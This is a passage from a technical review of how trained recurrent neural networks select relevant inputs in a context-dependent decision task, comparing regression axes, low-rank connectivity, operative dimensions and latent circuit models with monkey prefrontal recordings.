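Suppose we record this network over many trials and regress each unit's activity on the input signal $v$ and the stored value $k$, which can be read from the output. As long as $v$ and $k$ vary partly independently, the coefficients are the entries of $I$ and $m$, so the regression recovers the input axis and the choice axis exactly. But the formula for $x$ does not contain the selection vector $n$, so neither axis is an estimate of it.

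Networks of four units are enough to show how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose three such networks all have $m = (1,1,1,1)$ and $I = (1,-1,1,-1)$ and differ only in $n$.

| Network | $n$ | $a$ | $b$ | State after a unit pulse of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | moves from $I$ to $m$ and stays there |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | decays from $I$ to zero |
| 3 | (3, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | the same as network 1 at every moment |

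Networks 1 and 2 have the same input axis and the same direction for storing evidence, yet one integrates the input and the other ignores it. This difference shows in the time course of the activity but not in the axes. Networks 1 and 3 are harder to tell apart, because their activity is identical for every possible time course of this input. Unit 4 sends no output in network 1 but inhibits all units in network 3. Cutting its outgoing connections doesn't change network 1, but in network 3 it raises $a$ to 1.25, and any stored value then grows exponentially.

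The part of $n$ that distinguishes networks 1 and 3 is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to both $m$ and $I$. Independent noise in each unit would reveal it by pushing the state out of the plane spanned by $m$ and $I$. We could then recover the weights by regressing each state on the previous one. However, this method fits the dynamics rather than fitting axes to task variables, and it needs simultaneous recordings of all the units.

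### Regression in networks designed by hand

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic checked the theory in large simulated networks whose weights also contain a random part unrelated to $m$ and $n$. On average the state still lies in the $m$–$I$ plane, although the random part adds activity in all other directions.

One of their rank-one networks had to respond only if the average strength of a fluctuating input exceeded 0.5. They chose $m$ to overlap with the output weights and $n$ to overlap with $I$, and gave $m$ and $n$ another shared component, which creates two stable states for "respond" and "don't respond". This network is far from linear, but regressing activity on input strength and output still gave a choice axis highly correlated with $m$ and an input axis close to $I$.

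From this they predict that units with large choice coefficients should have stronger than average connections with each other. The choice axis alone doesn't support this prediction, which also needs an assumption about $n$. A large choice coefficient implies a large $m_i$, and hence strong incoming connections, but it implies strong outgoing connections only because $n$ shares a component with $m$ in this design.

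For the context-dependent task they built a network of rank two, with one pair of vectors for each stimulus feature. It does a simplified version, in which the network has to respond if the relevant feature is stronger than 0.5 and otherwise stay silent. The vector $n^{(1)}$ contains the input pattern of one feature, say motion, and $n^{(2)}$ that of colour. Each $m$ overlaps with its own $n$ along the direction of one cue input, and all four vectors share a component along the output weights. With $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ for the feedback along $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$, the steady state for motion satisfies

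$$\kappa_1 = \bar g\,\big[\,\rho_m\rho_n\,\kappa_1 + \beta_m\beta_n(\kappa_1+\kappa_2) + \sigma^2 c_1 + \rho_n\gamma_1\,\big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the average slope of the units, $c_1$ is the motion strength, $\gamma_1$ is the strength of the cue input along the motion pair's overlap, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the input pattern's entries, and the other constants are sizes of overlaps.

The cue and the stimulus strength appear in the same sum, so a negative cue works like a weaker stimulus. In the simulations, the cue $\gamma$ is 0.08 for the relevant feature and −0.18 for the irrelevant one. With $\rho_n = 1.38$ and $\sigma^2 = 1.44$, this is equivalent to adding about 0.08 to the relevant feature's strength and subtracting about 0.17 from the irrelevant one's. The network starts in the silent state, and a feature has to push it over a threshold into the responding state. The cue selects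 a feature by lowering the threshold for the relevant feature and raising it for the irrelevant one.

Regressing activity on both features, the context and the output gives choice and context axes that lie in the plane of $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$. The two stable states lie where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are equal, so the choice axis runs along the sum of the two vectors. The context axis arises because the state reaches the responding side by a different route in each context. Along each feature's input direction, activity is proportional to that feature's strength under either cue. The regression would therefore find stable axes and a fully decodable irrelevant input, as in the monkeys. It would not show that the mechanism is a shift of threshold, because the cue and the stimulus combine in the overlaps with $n^{(1)}$ and $n^{(2)}$, which the regression doesn't estimate.

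### Populations with different gains

A rank-one network can also select inputs through its near-linear dynamics, if the cue changes how responsive its units are. Around a given state, with $g_i$ for the slope of unit $i$, the overlap that determines how much of an input the network integrates becomes

$$b = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i n_i\, g_i\, I_i$$

The selection vector now has entries $n_i g_i / N$, and a cue can change it by changing the slopes. But if the entries of $m$, $n$ and the input vectors all come from a single Gaussian distribution, the selection vector's overlap with an input vector $I$ reduces to the average slope times the overlap between $n$ and $I$. Because the average slope is the same for motion and colour, a cue can turn both inputs up or down together, but it can't turn one down alone.

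With two populations, the context cue can reduce $b$ for one input without changing it for the other. Suppose that $n_i I_i$ averages 2 for motion and 0 for colour in half of the units, and that these averages are swapped in the other half. When all slopes are 1, $b$ is 1 for both inputs. If the cue "motion" drives the second half into saturation, where the slope is about 0.07, then $b$ stays at 1 for motion and falls to 0.07 for colour. The colour input still pushes the internal states along its own input pattern as strongly as before, so a decoder reads colour equally well in both contexts.

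To find out whether trained low-rank networks rely on such populations, researchers fitted Gaussian distributions to the units' entries in the connectivity and input vectors, then drew new networks from the fit. On the context-dependent task, networks drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians worked, but those drawn from a single Gaussian performed poorly, even when the researchers raised the rank and retrained the fitted distribution. In a trained network of rank one, $m$ served as the choice axis, and activity along each feature's own input axis still reflected that feature when it was irrelevant. The threshold network of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic needs only one population, but its task is just to detect whether a feature exceeds a fixed strength, and the network depends on strongly nonlinear jumps between two states.

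Rank and population structure limit a network in different ways. The rank $R$ sets how many numbers like $\kappa$ describe the feedback, and the populations set which rules those numbers can follow. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, showed that a single population strongly restricts the possible dynamics, whereas with enough populations a rank-$R$ network can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system. Populations also appeared in a network with no rank constraint reported for it. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* describes an RNN that learned to select one of two stimuli along a fixed output direction, as a model of auditory cortex, and it too relied on gating by distinct populations. (Others have built rival selection mechanisms into low-rank networks on purpose,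 as in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*.)

### Why the largest weight directions are a poor guide

We can approximate any matrix by one of low rank, and Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic suggest doing this to trained networks as a working hypothesis. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition,

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, w_i v_i^{\top}$$

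Each term has the form of a rank-one network that responds to activity along $v_i$ and produces a drive along $w_i$ with strength $s_i$. One keeps the $k$ strongest terms and runs the network with the reduced matrix.

Krause and colleagues tried this on their 20 networks for the context-dependent task and on 20 more that produced sine waves of a requested frequency, all trained without any constraint on the weights. In both tasks, fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity. But the weight matrices were high-dimensional throughout training, and their rank depended mostly on the rank of the random matrix from which training began. Restoring the original performance took 88 of the 100 singular directions in the example network for the context-dependent task, and 86 in the sine-wave example. Even this was by a lenient criterion, which allowed a mean squared error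 up to four times that of the full network, or typical errors up to twice as large.

Adding directions didn't improve performance steadily, either. With 60 singular directions, one network took the average state to the correct endpoint for each choice in one context. With the 61st direction added, both choices led to the same endpoint. The dynamics had changed only slightly, but the change affected the region where the state begins a trial, and a small push there determines which endpoint it reaches.

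A singular value measures how much a weight matrix amplifies a pattern of activity, whether or not that pattern ever occurs. Suppose a matrix amplifies pattern $p$ tenfold and passes on pattern $q$ unchanged. If the network's activity only ever contains $q$, the amplification of $p$ plays no part in the computation, even though $p$ has the larger singular value. Random initial weights strongly amplify many patterns that the trained network never produces.

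Looking only at activity can also mislead, because activity can hide structure in the weights. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) gives a theory in which structure in the connections is undetectable in the activity of single units but dramatically changes the activity of the population. So it makes sense to look at the weights and the activity together.

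### Operative dimensions

Krause and colleagues find the task-relevant subspace by identifying which directions in the weight matrix, when removed, change the network's next step at the states it visits.

They first chose the states. For the context-dependent task, they averaged trajectories over trials for eight conditions, one for each combination of context (two), choice (two), and whether the two inputs agreed. They took 15 states evenly spaced in time along each average, 120 in total.

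At each of these states they remove a direction $a$ of length 1 from everything the weights can produce, and compare the next state with and without it:

$$\hat W = W - a\,(a^{\top} W), \qquad \Delta(a) = |x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1}| = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\, |a \cdot W r|$$

where $r = f(x)$. The direction with the largest effect is the one along $Wr$, the recurrent drive at that moment, and removing any direction at right angles to it has no effect at all. So each state contributes a single local direction, and finding it takes one matrix multiplication.

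The third step combines the local directions. Each one, multiplied by its effect, becomes a column of a large matrix, and the left singular vectors $q_1, q_2, \dots$ of that matrix, in order of importance, are the operative dimensions. Finally, they test the result by running the network on the first $k$ dimensions alone, with the weights

$$W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,(q_i^{\top} W)$$

These are operative column dimensions, because the drive $Wr$ is always a weighted sum of the columns of $W$. The column space, which is the span of the columns, contains every pattern of drive the recurrent connections can produce. The row space, which is the span of the rows, contains the activity patterns those connections respond to. In a rank-one network, the column space is the line along $m$ and the row space is the line along $n$.

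For row dimensions, one removes $a$ from the patterns to which the weights respond. The effect on the next state is then

$$\Delta(a) = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\, |W a|\,|a \cdot r|$$

A row direction matters only if the activity has a component along it and the weights pass that component on. No simple formula gives the best direction in this case, so Krause and colleagues searched for it numerically.

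Fifteen column dimensions or 27 row dimensions were enough to restore performance on the context-dependent task, compared with 88 singular directions in the example network by the same criterion. Sine-wave networks needed 29 column dimensions or 41 row dimensions. The reduced networks stayed close to the original trajectories as well as the original output. Adding the first few dimensions often made performance worse, because they mostly support states late in the trial and can't sustain the activity needed at the beginning. After that, performance improved smoothly as dimensions were added.

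### What the operative subspace contains

In the formula for column dimensions, each state contributes $Wr$ multiplied by a constant, so the operative column dimensions are the principal components of the recurrent drive, computed without subtracting the mean. If the activity $r$ occupies few dimensions, $Wr$ can't occupy more, whatever $W$ is, which makes the small number of operative dimensions less surprising. Krause and colleagues point out this bound, and they found a small sufficient subspace at every stage of training. The 15 dimensions therefore show that the rest of the matrix hardly contributes along the trajectories of this task, and that the network still works, with noise, when run without it. They aren't evidence that training organised the weights into a low-rank form.

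The subspace retains the mechanism described in 2013. In one representative network, the first few operative dimensions were enough to keep the directions of the line attractor and the selection vector close to the original ones. But the method doesn't identify either one, because it ranks directions by their effect on the next state and uses no information about motion, colour or choice. In a rank-one network, the column dimension is exactly $m$, while the row direction with the largest local effect lies halfway between $n$ and the current activity (or its negative, if the two point in opposing directions). Row dimensions therefore mix the direction the weights select with the network's current activity. Langdon and Engel's latent circuit model, by contrast, fits a small circuit whose nodes have a meaning in the task.

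The choice between columns and rows matters when comparing these subspaces with decoded axes. The column dimensions were almost at right angles to the input weights, and a few row dimensions were weakly aligned with them. External inputs reach the state through $W_{in}$, so they don't need to lie in the column space of $W$. Regression can return an encoding axis for colour that nearly equals the colour input weights, as it did in the network of Mante and colleagues on motion trials. Such an axis would lie mostly outside the column subspace even if the network depends on colour in the other context. Whether the network uses an input depends on whether the recurrent weights respond to it, which is determined by the rows.

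The task-relevant subspace can also have more dimensions than the computation has variables. The reduced model in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* has only one variable, the position along a fitted curve. To find the curve, one takes the slowest direction of the linearised dynamics at a fixed point (or the unstable direction, if there is one) and extends it with a polynomial fitted to simulated trajectories. Once the initial transients had decayed, the model reproduced the full network's trajectories with a normalised error of about 0.03 while the sensory inputs were on. A curve needs only one coordinate but can bend through many dimensions of activity space, and a linear subspace that contains it has to include all of them. The reduced model also leaves out the fast transients, which the operative dimensions have to reproduce.

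### Comparing subspaces

We can compare two directions, given by unit vectors $a$ and $b$, using the angle whose cosine is $|a \cdot b|$. This isn't enough for subspaces with several dimensions, because the same subspace has many possible sets of axes. For example, if we rotate the axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ by 45 degrees within their plane, every new axis is 45 degrees from every old one, even though the plane hasn't changed.

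Principal angles avoid this problem. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one among the directions at right angles to those already chosen. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $Q_1^{\top} Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles. For the rotated plane, both angles are 0 degrees. Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, because they share a line.

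The angles between a decoded subspace and a weight-based one are meaningful only relative to the angles expected by chance. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random directions are typically about 85 degrees apart. But the smallest principal angle between two random 15-dimensional subspaces is near 45 degrees, because it is measured between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. A smallest angle of that size would therefore be no evidence that the decoded and weight-based subspaces are related.

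Krause and colleagues tested whether the network uses the same weights in different conditions. They computed operative dimensions separately for each context and for each choice, then measured the angles between them. Dimensions from the two contexts were only weakly aligned, while those from the two choices were more strongly aligned. Because the angles were between pairs of single dimensions, a rotation of the axes could in principle have produced some of the difference. To test this in a way that doesn't have this weakness, they ran the network with only the dimensions from one context. It performed poorly in the other context, whereas dimensions from one choice worked comparatively well for the other choice.

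They conclude that the network integrates evidence with different weight subspaces in the two contexts and reuses the same ones for both choices. This fits the earlier picture of one line attractor per context, with similar dynamics all along each line. The result may also partly reflect the cue, which holds the state at a different place in each context. The recurrent drive that helps keep the state there counts towards the operative dimensions, even if it plays no part in integrating evidence. The endpoints for the two choices lie on opposite sides along much the same direction, so they would share a subspace almost automatically. Subtracting each context's average drive before combining the local directions could test this.

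Individual units in the same networks didn't fall into obvious groups by context or choice, either in their connections or in their contributions to the operative dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with an account in which each cue silences its own population, but it doesn't refute that account. The researchers looked only at simple totals for each unit, which might not reveal populations defined by the relation between a unit's inputs and outputs.

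### Dependence on the sampled states

Operative dimensions reproduce a network's dynamics only in the regions of state space sampled to find them. When Krause and colleagues sampled random states instead of states along the trajectories, the reduced networks performed much worse. Sampling along average trajectories is also a problem, because an average can pass through states that no single trial visits. The number of dimensions needed grows with the complexity of the task. Sine-wave networks with more inputs and outputs needed more of them, and a 200-unit network that classified handwritten digits from one pixel at a time needed 58 to reach 95% of its original accuracy.

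A small subspace can leave out what a network needs for a task that demands more precision. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to stop at a reward zone on a track. The zone was unmarked on half of the trials, so the agent had to work out its own location by adding up its speed. The two leading singular directions of the recurrent weights carried this location, and five were enough to obtain more than 75% of rewards, but getting above 99% took at least 224. At speeds the agent hadn't met in training, its first stops were accurate only with more than 128 directions.

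The later, weaker directions correct errors. When Hawes and Nolan changed the agent's speed for a single step, the location signal in the two leading directions became inaccurate, then returned to the correct value on the next step. When they reduced the weights to rank two just before that step, the signal didn't recover. Deleting the weak connections from the later directions to the leading two reduced reward on unmarked trials to zero.

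Hawes and Nolan ranked directions by singular value, so 224 may be an overestimate, and fewer operative dimensions might suffice. However, those dimensions would have to be calculated from the right states. Average trajectories under familiar speeds contain few of the errors that these weights correct, so an analysis that samples only those averages could discard the corrections as irrelevant. It would be sensible to sample perturbed trials and unfamiliar inputs too. In the context-dependent task, that would mean including states reached after unusually strong irrelevant inputs.

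## Do decoded axes agree with the circuit that drives the choice?

Operative dimensions come without labels such as motion, cue or choice, but the latent circuit model of Langdon and Engel includes these labels from the start. It treats the activity of a large network as a mixture of the activities of a few nodes that excite and inhibit each other. Each node stands for one task variable. In their networks, the circuit's motion axis differs from a linear decoder's. Irrelevant motion seems to persist at full strength along the decoder's axis, but the network suppresses it along the circuit's axis.

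### The latent circuit model

Let $y$ list the activities of the $N$ units. The model assumes that

$$y = Qx$$

where $x$ has one entry per node of the small, "latent" circuit and $Q$ has one column per node. The column $q_i$ is the pattern that appears across the units when only node $i$ is active. All columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so we can recover the nodes' activities from the units' as $x = Q^{\top} y$. With the time constant set to 1, the nodes follow the same kind of equation as the full network,

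$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f(w\,x + w_{in}\, u), \qquad z = w_{out}\, x$$

with the rectifier as $f$. The interactions in $w$ are what TDR lacks. In a regression, motion and choice are separate columns of a table, whereas here the activity of a choice node has to arise from the sensory nodes that drive it.

Langdon and Engel used eight nodes: two for context, two for motion (left and right), two for colour (red and green) and two for choice. For their main networks, they let each input reach only its own node and each output read only its own choice node, so the nodes' meanings were fixed before the fit. They then adjusted $Q$ and the circuit's weights to minimise

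$$L = \sum_{\text{trials, times}} |y - Qx| + |z - w_{out}\,x|$$

The first term penalises errors in reproducing the activity and the second penalises errors in reproducing the behaviour. The network's own weights don't appear in $L$, so they can serve as an independent check.

### From the small circuit to the large weight matrix

If the fit were perfect, the circuit's weights would have to be present in the network's. Differentiating $y = Qx$ and multiplying by $Q^{\top}$ gives $dx/dt = Q^{\top} dy/dt$. Inserting the two equations of motion, the leak terms cancel, which leaves

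$$Q^{\top} f(W Q x + W_{in} u) = f(w x + w_{in} u)$$

When everything inside $f$ is positive, the rectifier changes nothing and we can drop it:

$$Q^{\top} W Q\, x + Q^{\top} W_{in}\, u = w x + w_{in} u$$

If this holds for states and inputs that vary freely in every direction, the matrices on the two sides must match:

$$Q^{\top} W Q = w, \qquad Q^{\top} W_{in} = w_{in}$$

To illustrate the first equation, suppose a network has four units, with the node for the cue "motion" spread evenly over units 1 and 2 and the node for red spread evenly over units 3 and 4. The circuit's weight from the cue to red is then half the sum of the four weights from units 1 and 2 to units 3 and 4. If unit 1 excites units 3 and 4 with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, while unit 2 inhibits them with weights of −1.0 and −1.4, the sum is −2 and the circuit's weight is −1, so the cue node inhibits the red node even though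 unit 1 excites both of the red node's units.

To change the circuit's weight from node $j$ to node $i$ by $c$, we add $c\, q_i q_j^{\top}$ to $W$. Halving the inhibition in the example means setting $c$ to 0.5, which raises each of the four weights by 0.25. No other weight of the circuit changes, because the columns of $Q$ are orthogonal.

None of this requires $W$ to have low rank. But the match is only approximate, because the fit is never perfect and the task's inputs don't vary freely. The left and right motion inputs always add up to the same total, apart from noise, so many combinations never occur. The derivation also drops the rectifier by assuming that all units are above threshold, while inhibition has its strongest effect by pushing units below threshold. How well the weights match therefore has to be measured.

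### Inhibition by the cue

The main example network had 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units. The context cue ended 200 milliseconds before the stimulus began, so the network had to remember the context. After training, eight principal components accounted for 97.9% of the variance in the network's activity, which makes eight nodes a reasonable choice for the latent circuit. On test trials, the latent circuit reproduced the activity with an R-squared of 0.96.

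The circuit's weights are easy to interpret. The nodes for rightward motion and red excite the node for "right", and those for leftward motion and green excite the node for "left". The node for the cue "motion" inhibits both colour nodes, and the node for the cue "colour" inhibits both motion nodes. The cue therefore inhibits the nodes that receive the irrelevant input before it arrives, so little of that input affects the choice. Modellers had designed circuits like this by hand long before anyone trained RNNs on the task.

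Langdon and Engel computed $Q^{\top} W Q$ from the network's real weights and found that it had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted $w$. They then weakened the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes by adding the corresponding rank-one pattern to the network's weight matrix. As expected, colour then influenced choices on motion trials. Weakening the excitation from red to "right" also had the expected effect, making the network choose "right" less often on colour trials.

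These two experiments are the best evidence in the paper. Each changes the 2,500 weights along a single pattern, and the two patterns cause the different errors expected from the small circuit. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this match. The experiments show that this inhibition helps keep colour out of the choice, though other connections could also contribute.

### Two hundred networks

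Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random weights, fitted 100 latent circuits to each, and kept the ten best. The ten circuits for one network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their weights. Circuits from different networks varied about four times as much. They formed three clusters, and a circuit fitted the activity of a network from its own cluster significantly better than that of a network from another cluster.

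In the largest cluster, the circuits were roughly symmetric between left and right and between motion and colour. The other two clusters were asymmetric and were mirror images of each other. In one of them, the "colour" cue inhibits the node for rightward motion more than the node for leftward motion. On colour trials this shifts activity along the motion axis towards "left", and a bias towards "right" in the colour nodes compensates, which keeps choices balanced. Langdon and Engel describe the irrelevant motion responses in these networks as "not suppressed but shifted". They still count all three clusters as variants of one suppression mechanism, because in every cluster the context nodes inhibit the irrelevant sensory nodes. This is a fair description of the weights, but it means that a shared circuit can produce different activity, even along the circuit's own axes.

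### Two axes for motion

To compare this with decoding, Langdon and Engel fitted a linear decoder that predicts signed motion strength from the activity at each time step of the stimulus period. R-squared was 0.53 on test trials, almost the same as on the trials used for fitting. Activity along the decoding axis reflected motion strength as clearly on colour trials as on motion trials. They defined the circuit's motion axis as the column of $Q$ for rightward motion minus the column for leftward motion. Activity along this axis varied with motion strength on motion trials, but much less on colour trials.

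Both readings describe the same activity correctly. They differ because the decoder uses one set of weights to predict motion strength in both contexts, which gives more weight to directions where the signal doesn't depend on context. Suppose motion of strength $m$ moves the state along direction A by $m$ when motion is relevant and by $0.1m$ when it isn't, and along direction B by $0.3m$ in both contexts. Without noise, the best decoder multiplies the position along B by 3.33 and gives A zero weight, even though relevant motion moves the state further along A. With independent noise of variance 0.01 along each direction, and a variance of 1 for $m$, the weight on B is still more than 11 times the weight on A. The decoder's output for irrelevant motion is then 80% of its output for relevant motion, although the signal along A is 90% smaller.

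So a decoder can find an unsuppressed motion signal in a network that suppresses most of its motion signal. TDR likewise still shows the irrelevant input in the rank-one networks of *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, although the cue there weakens that input's overlap with a fixed selection vector. The 2013 recordings, in which irrelevant inputs persist, therefore don't rule out an inhibitory circuit.

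Langdon and Engel tested which axis matters for behaviour by adding activity to the network along each one. Adding activity along the circuit's axis, towards rightward motion, shifted choices on motion trials as if the dots had moved further to the right. Adding the same amount along the decoding axis had little effect. They conclude that the decoder trades behavioural relevance for accuracy, and that the irrelevant motion it detects doesn't drive choices.

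The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because pushing activity along the decoding weights doesn't reproduce the change that a stimulus causes. In the earlier two-unit example, the decoding axis was $(1, -1)$ and the encoding axis was $(1, 0)$. Suppose the network's choice depends on the sum of the two units. Raising $s$ by 1 raises the sum by 1, so $s$ drives the choice, but a push along $(1, -1)$ leaves the sum unchanged. Someone who stimulated along the decoding axis would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use $s$.

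The circuit's axis has an advantage in this experiment because the columns of $Q$ are activity patterns, which makes it close to an encoding axis. We should expect such an axis to have more effect than a decoding axis even if both methods had identified the same motion signal. A fairer test would convert the decoder's weights $w$ into an encoding pattern, $Cw$, with the formula of Haufe and colleagues, and push the network's activity along that pattern. If this also had no effect, it would be good evidence that the network carries a motion signal it doesn't use. The existing test does show that a decoder's weights can be a bad guide to where to stimulate, even in a network where the decoded variable matters on half of the trials.

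### The monkey recordings again

Langdon and Engel also fitted latent circuits to Mante and colleagues' recordings. They kept the neurons with at least four correct trials in each of the 72 conditions (483 from monkey A and 323 from monkey F) and averaged their activity over trials. They then projected the averages onto the principal components that explained half of the variance, 40 for monkey A and 31 for monkey F.

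The fitted circuits resembled those of the trained networks, with each context node inhibiting the irrelevant sensory nodes. Along the circuits' motion and colour axes, both monkeys' motion and colour signals were significantly weaker when irrelevant. In monkey F, irrelevant motion was suppressed less than irrelevant colour, which fits the monkey's behaviour, since irrelevant motion had some influence on its choices. Mante and colleagues, and later Aoi and colleagues, had found much less suppression in the same recordings.

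The model fit the activity well, with an R-squared of 0.88 for monkey A and 0.76 for monkey F, but these figures cover only activity within the eight-dimensional subspace that the model selected. That subspace held 11.0% of the total variance in monkey A and 7.0% in monkey F, though low figures are normal for task variables in prefrontal cortex. The choice of subspace also depended partly on behaviour. Fitting the activity well conflicted with performing the task well, so Langdon and Engel balanced the two and required the circuit to perform the task. With 40 dimensions to choose from, this requirement could lead the model to select a subspace in which the irrelevant input is weak, because a small circuit does the task more easily there.

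They tested for something close to this by assigning the recorded activity to the wrong conditions, keeping the inputs and outputs correct, and fitting new circuits. For both the monkeys and a trained network, circuits fitted to the real activity resembled each other significantly more than they resembled circuits fitted to the shuffled activity. In the trained-network example, the correlation between two fits was 0.99 with real activity and 0.45 when one fit used shuffled activity. The shuffled fits performed the task almost as well despite this difference, so the activity helps determine the weights. But the comparison covers the whole weight matrix, and the shuffled fits might also have inhibited the irrelevant nodes, because with rectified nodes the cue can change the effect of colour only by switching some node on or off, and the colour nodes are the obvious candidates. Counting how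 often the shuffled fits contain this inhibition would show how much of it comes from the data.

### Switching off the interactions

Langdon and Engel attribute the disagreement with earlier analyses to the interactions between nodes. To test this, they set all the circuit's recurrent weights to zero and refitted the monkey data. Suppression weakened, much as in the earlier analyses, though monkey F's colour signal remained suppressed. The subspace now captured only 0.6% of the variance in monkey A and 1.1% in monkey F.

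This supports their explanation of the disagreement, but the fall in variance is weaker evidence for suppression than it may seem. Without recurrent weights, the circuit can't accumulate evidence towards a choice, because its nodes have a time constant of only 50 milliseconds. Losing the choice signal could account for much of the fall from 11.0% to 0.6%, since that signal is a large part of the task-related activity in these recordings. TDR doesn't have this limitation, because it takes the animal's choice as given. A closer comparison would keep the accumulation and remove only the connections from the context nodes to the sensory nodes.

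### Error trials

Researchers can no longer stimulate these animals along the new axes, so Langdon and Engel used the monkeys' errors as a natural experiment. If the cue sometimes fails to suppress the irrelevant input, that input should be stronger on error trials than on correct ones. They tested this on trials where motion and colour favoured opposite choices, because failing to select the right input does the most harm there. In both monkeys and both contexts, the irrelevant signal was larger on error trials.

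The measure was the absolute size of the signal, which noise tends to inflate, and the averages for error trials could be based on as few as one trial per neuron. Noise alone can't explain the result, though, because it should also have inflated the relevant signal, which was significantly smaller on error trials.

A small amount of choice activity along the sensory axes is harder to exclude. On these trials, correct choices agree with the relevant input and errors agree with the irrelevant one. On errors, a trace of the choice signal would therefore add to the irrelevant signal and subtract from the relevant one, which is the observed pattern. Langdon and Engel sorted the activity by choice and found that activity along the motion and colour axes did not simply follow the choice, which makes this explanation less likely. The error-trial test links the circuit's axes to behaviour, as they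 argue, but it can't show that activity along those axes caused the mistakes. Running the same test on the TDR axes would also be informative, because if the irrelevant signal grew on errors there too, the test wouldn't favour either set of axes.

### Suppression and the selection vector

The inhibitory circuit is consistent with the mechanism proposed in 2013, in which the irrelevant input enters the network but lies at right angles to the selection vector. Langdon and Engel found that mechanism in their 200 networks. When linearised near the choice axis, every network had one eigenvalue close to zero and the others negative, and the relevant input overlapped more with the selection vector than the irrelevant input did. The same was true of the fitted latent circuits. Langdon and Engel call the selection vector a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit.

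Two nodes are enough to see how both descriptions can be right. Let $c$ be the activity of a colour node and $v$ that of a choice node:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -c + f(u - h), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -v + f(v + kc)$$

Here $u$ is the colour input and $k$ is the weight from colour to choice. The inhibition $h$ is 0 under the cue "colour" and 1 under the cue "motion". The choice node excites itself just enough to hold its value.

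A colour input of 0.15 drives $c$ to 0.15 under the cue "colour", and $v$ grows steadily. Under the cue "motion", the colour node receives a total drive of 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. This suppresses the node's activity, which stays at zero, so $v$ doesn't change.

We can also describe the same network by its drives, the quantities inside $f$. With colour input, the colour node's drive is 0.15 under the cue "colour" and −0.85 under the cue "motion". Without it, the drives are 0 and −1. Colour therefore changes the drive by the same amount in both contexts, and a decoder fitted to the drives and the cue recovers colour perfectly. Switching the cue from "colour" to "motion" changes the slope of $f$ at the colour node from 1 to 0. If we linearise the equations for the drives, the selection vector is $(k, 1)$ under "colour" and $(0, 1)$ under "motion". In this description, the colour input is intact under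 both cues, and the "motion" cue turns the selection vector away from it.

Whether a network "suppresses" an input or "selects against" it can therefore depend on which of two equivalent quantities we call its activity. Langdon and Engel's $y$ is measured after the rectifier, while the 2013 linearisation used internal states, before $f$ is applied. But the selection vector describes the mechanism less specifically than the circuit does, because anything that flattens a node's slope removes that node's entry from the vector, whether it is inhibition below a threshold or excitation into saturation.

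### How far the result depends on the design

Some trained networks do use saturation. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained networks of 100 units with a rectifier, a sigmoid (which levels off at 0 and 1) or a hyperbolic tangent as the nonlinearity. For each nonlinearity, they trained one set of networks in which every unit was either excitatory or inhibitory and one set without that constraint. They then fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks of each kind, giving the nodes the same nonlinearity as the units.

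In the networks with rectified or sigmoid units, the cue inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes, as before. In the networks with hyperbolic tangent units, the cue pushed the irrelevant nodes towards +1, where extra input hardly changes them, and the relevant nodes towards −1. The two groups cancelled at the output until a relevant stimulus raised its node into the steep part of the hyperbolic tangent curve.

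The two circuits should respond differently to irrelevant inputs stronger than any in training. In the two-node example, a colour input of 1.5 would overcome the inhibition of 1 and reach the choice, whereas a saturated node would stay saturated. When Tolmachev and Engel tried such inputs, the irrelevant stimulus biased the choices of rectified and sigmoid networks but not those of hyperbolic tangent networks. This is a stronger test of the circuits than another good fit, because the inputs lay outside the conditions used to find them.

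The inhibition that Langdon and Engel found depends on the nonlinearity, not on having separate excitatory and inhibitory units. In their tests, slightly smoothing the rectifier or giving the units different gains made no difference. Tolmachev and Engel list the 2013 network among those with hyperbolic tangent units. In their own networks of that type, the irrelevant input spread the fixed points out much more than in their other networks. Fully saturated nodes shouldn't allow this, so the eight-node circuit probably misses part of how these networks carry the irrelevant input. The 2013 report of a persistent irrelevant input and the 2025 report of a suppressed one may both be right about the networks they describe.

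Rectified or sigmoid units are more plausible for the brain because firing rates can't be negative. Tolmachev and Engel add that people become worse at ignoring an irrelevant stimulus when it is strong, as in the Stroop test, where a colour word printed in a different colour slows readers down and causes errors. Inhibition is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about prefrontal cortex, but the argument for it rests on plausibility, and the recordings haven't confirmed it or ruled it out.

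The training objective may matter as much as the units. Langdon and Engel added noise to every unit and penalised high activity, and both can raise the training loss when a network carries information that the task doesn't need. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, systematically varied the noise and the penalty in networks of 50 rectified units. Each trial showed a colour and then a shape, and their combination determined whether a reward followed. The shape could also be wide or narrow, but its width never affected the reward.

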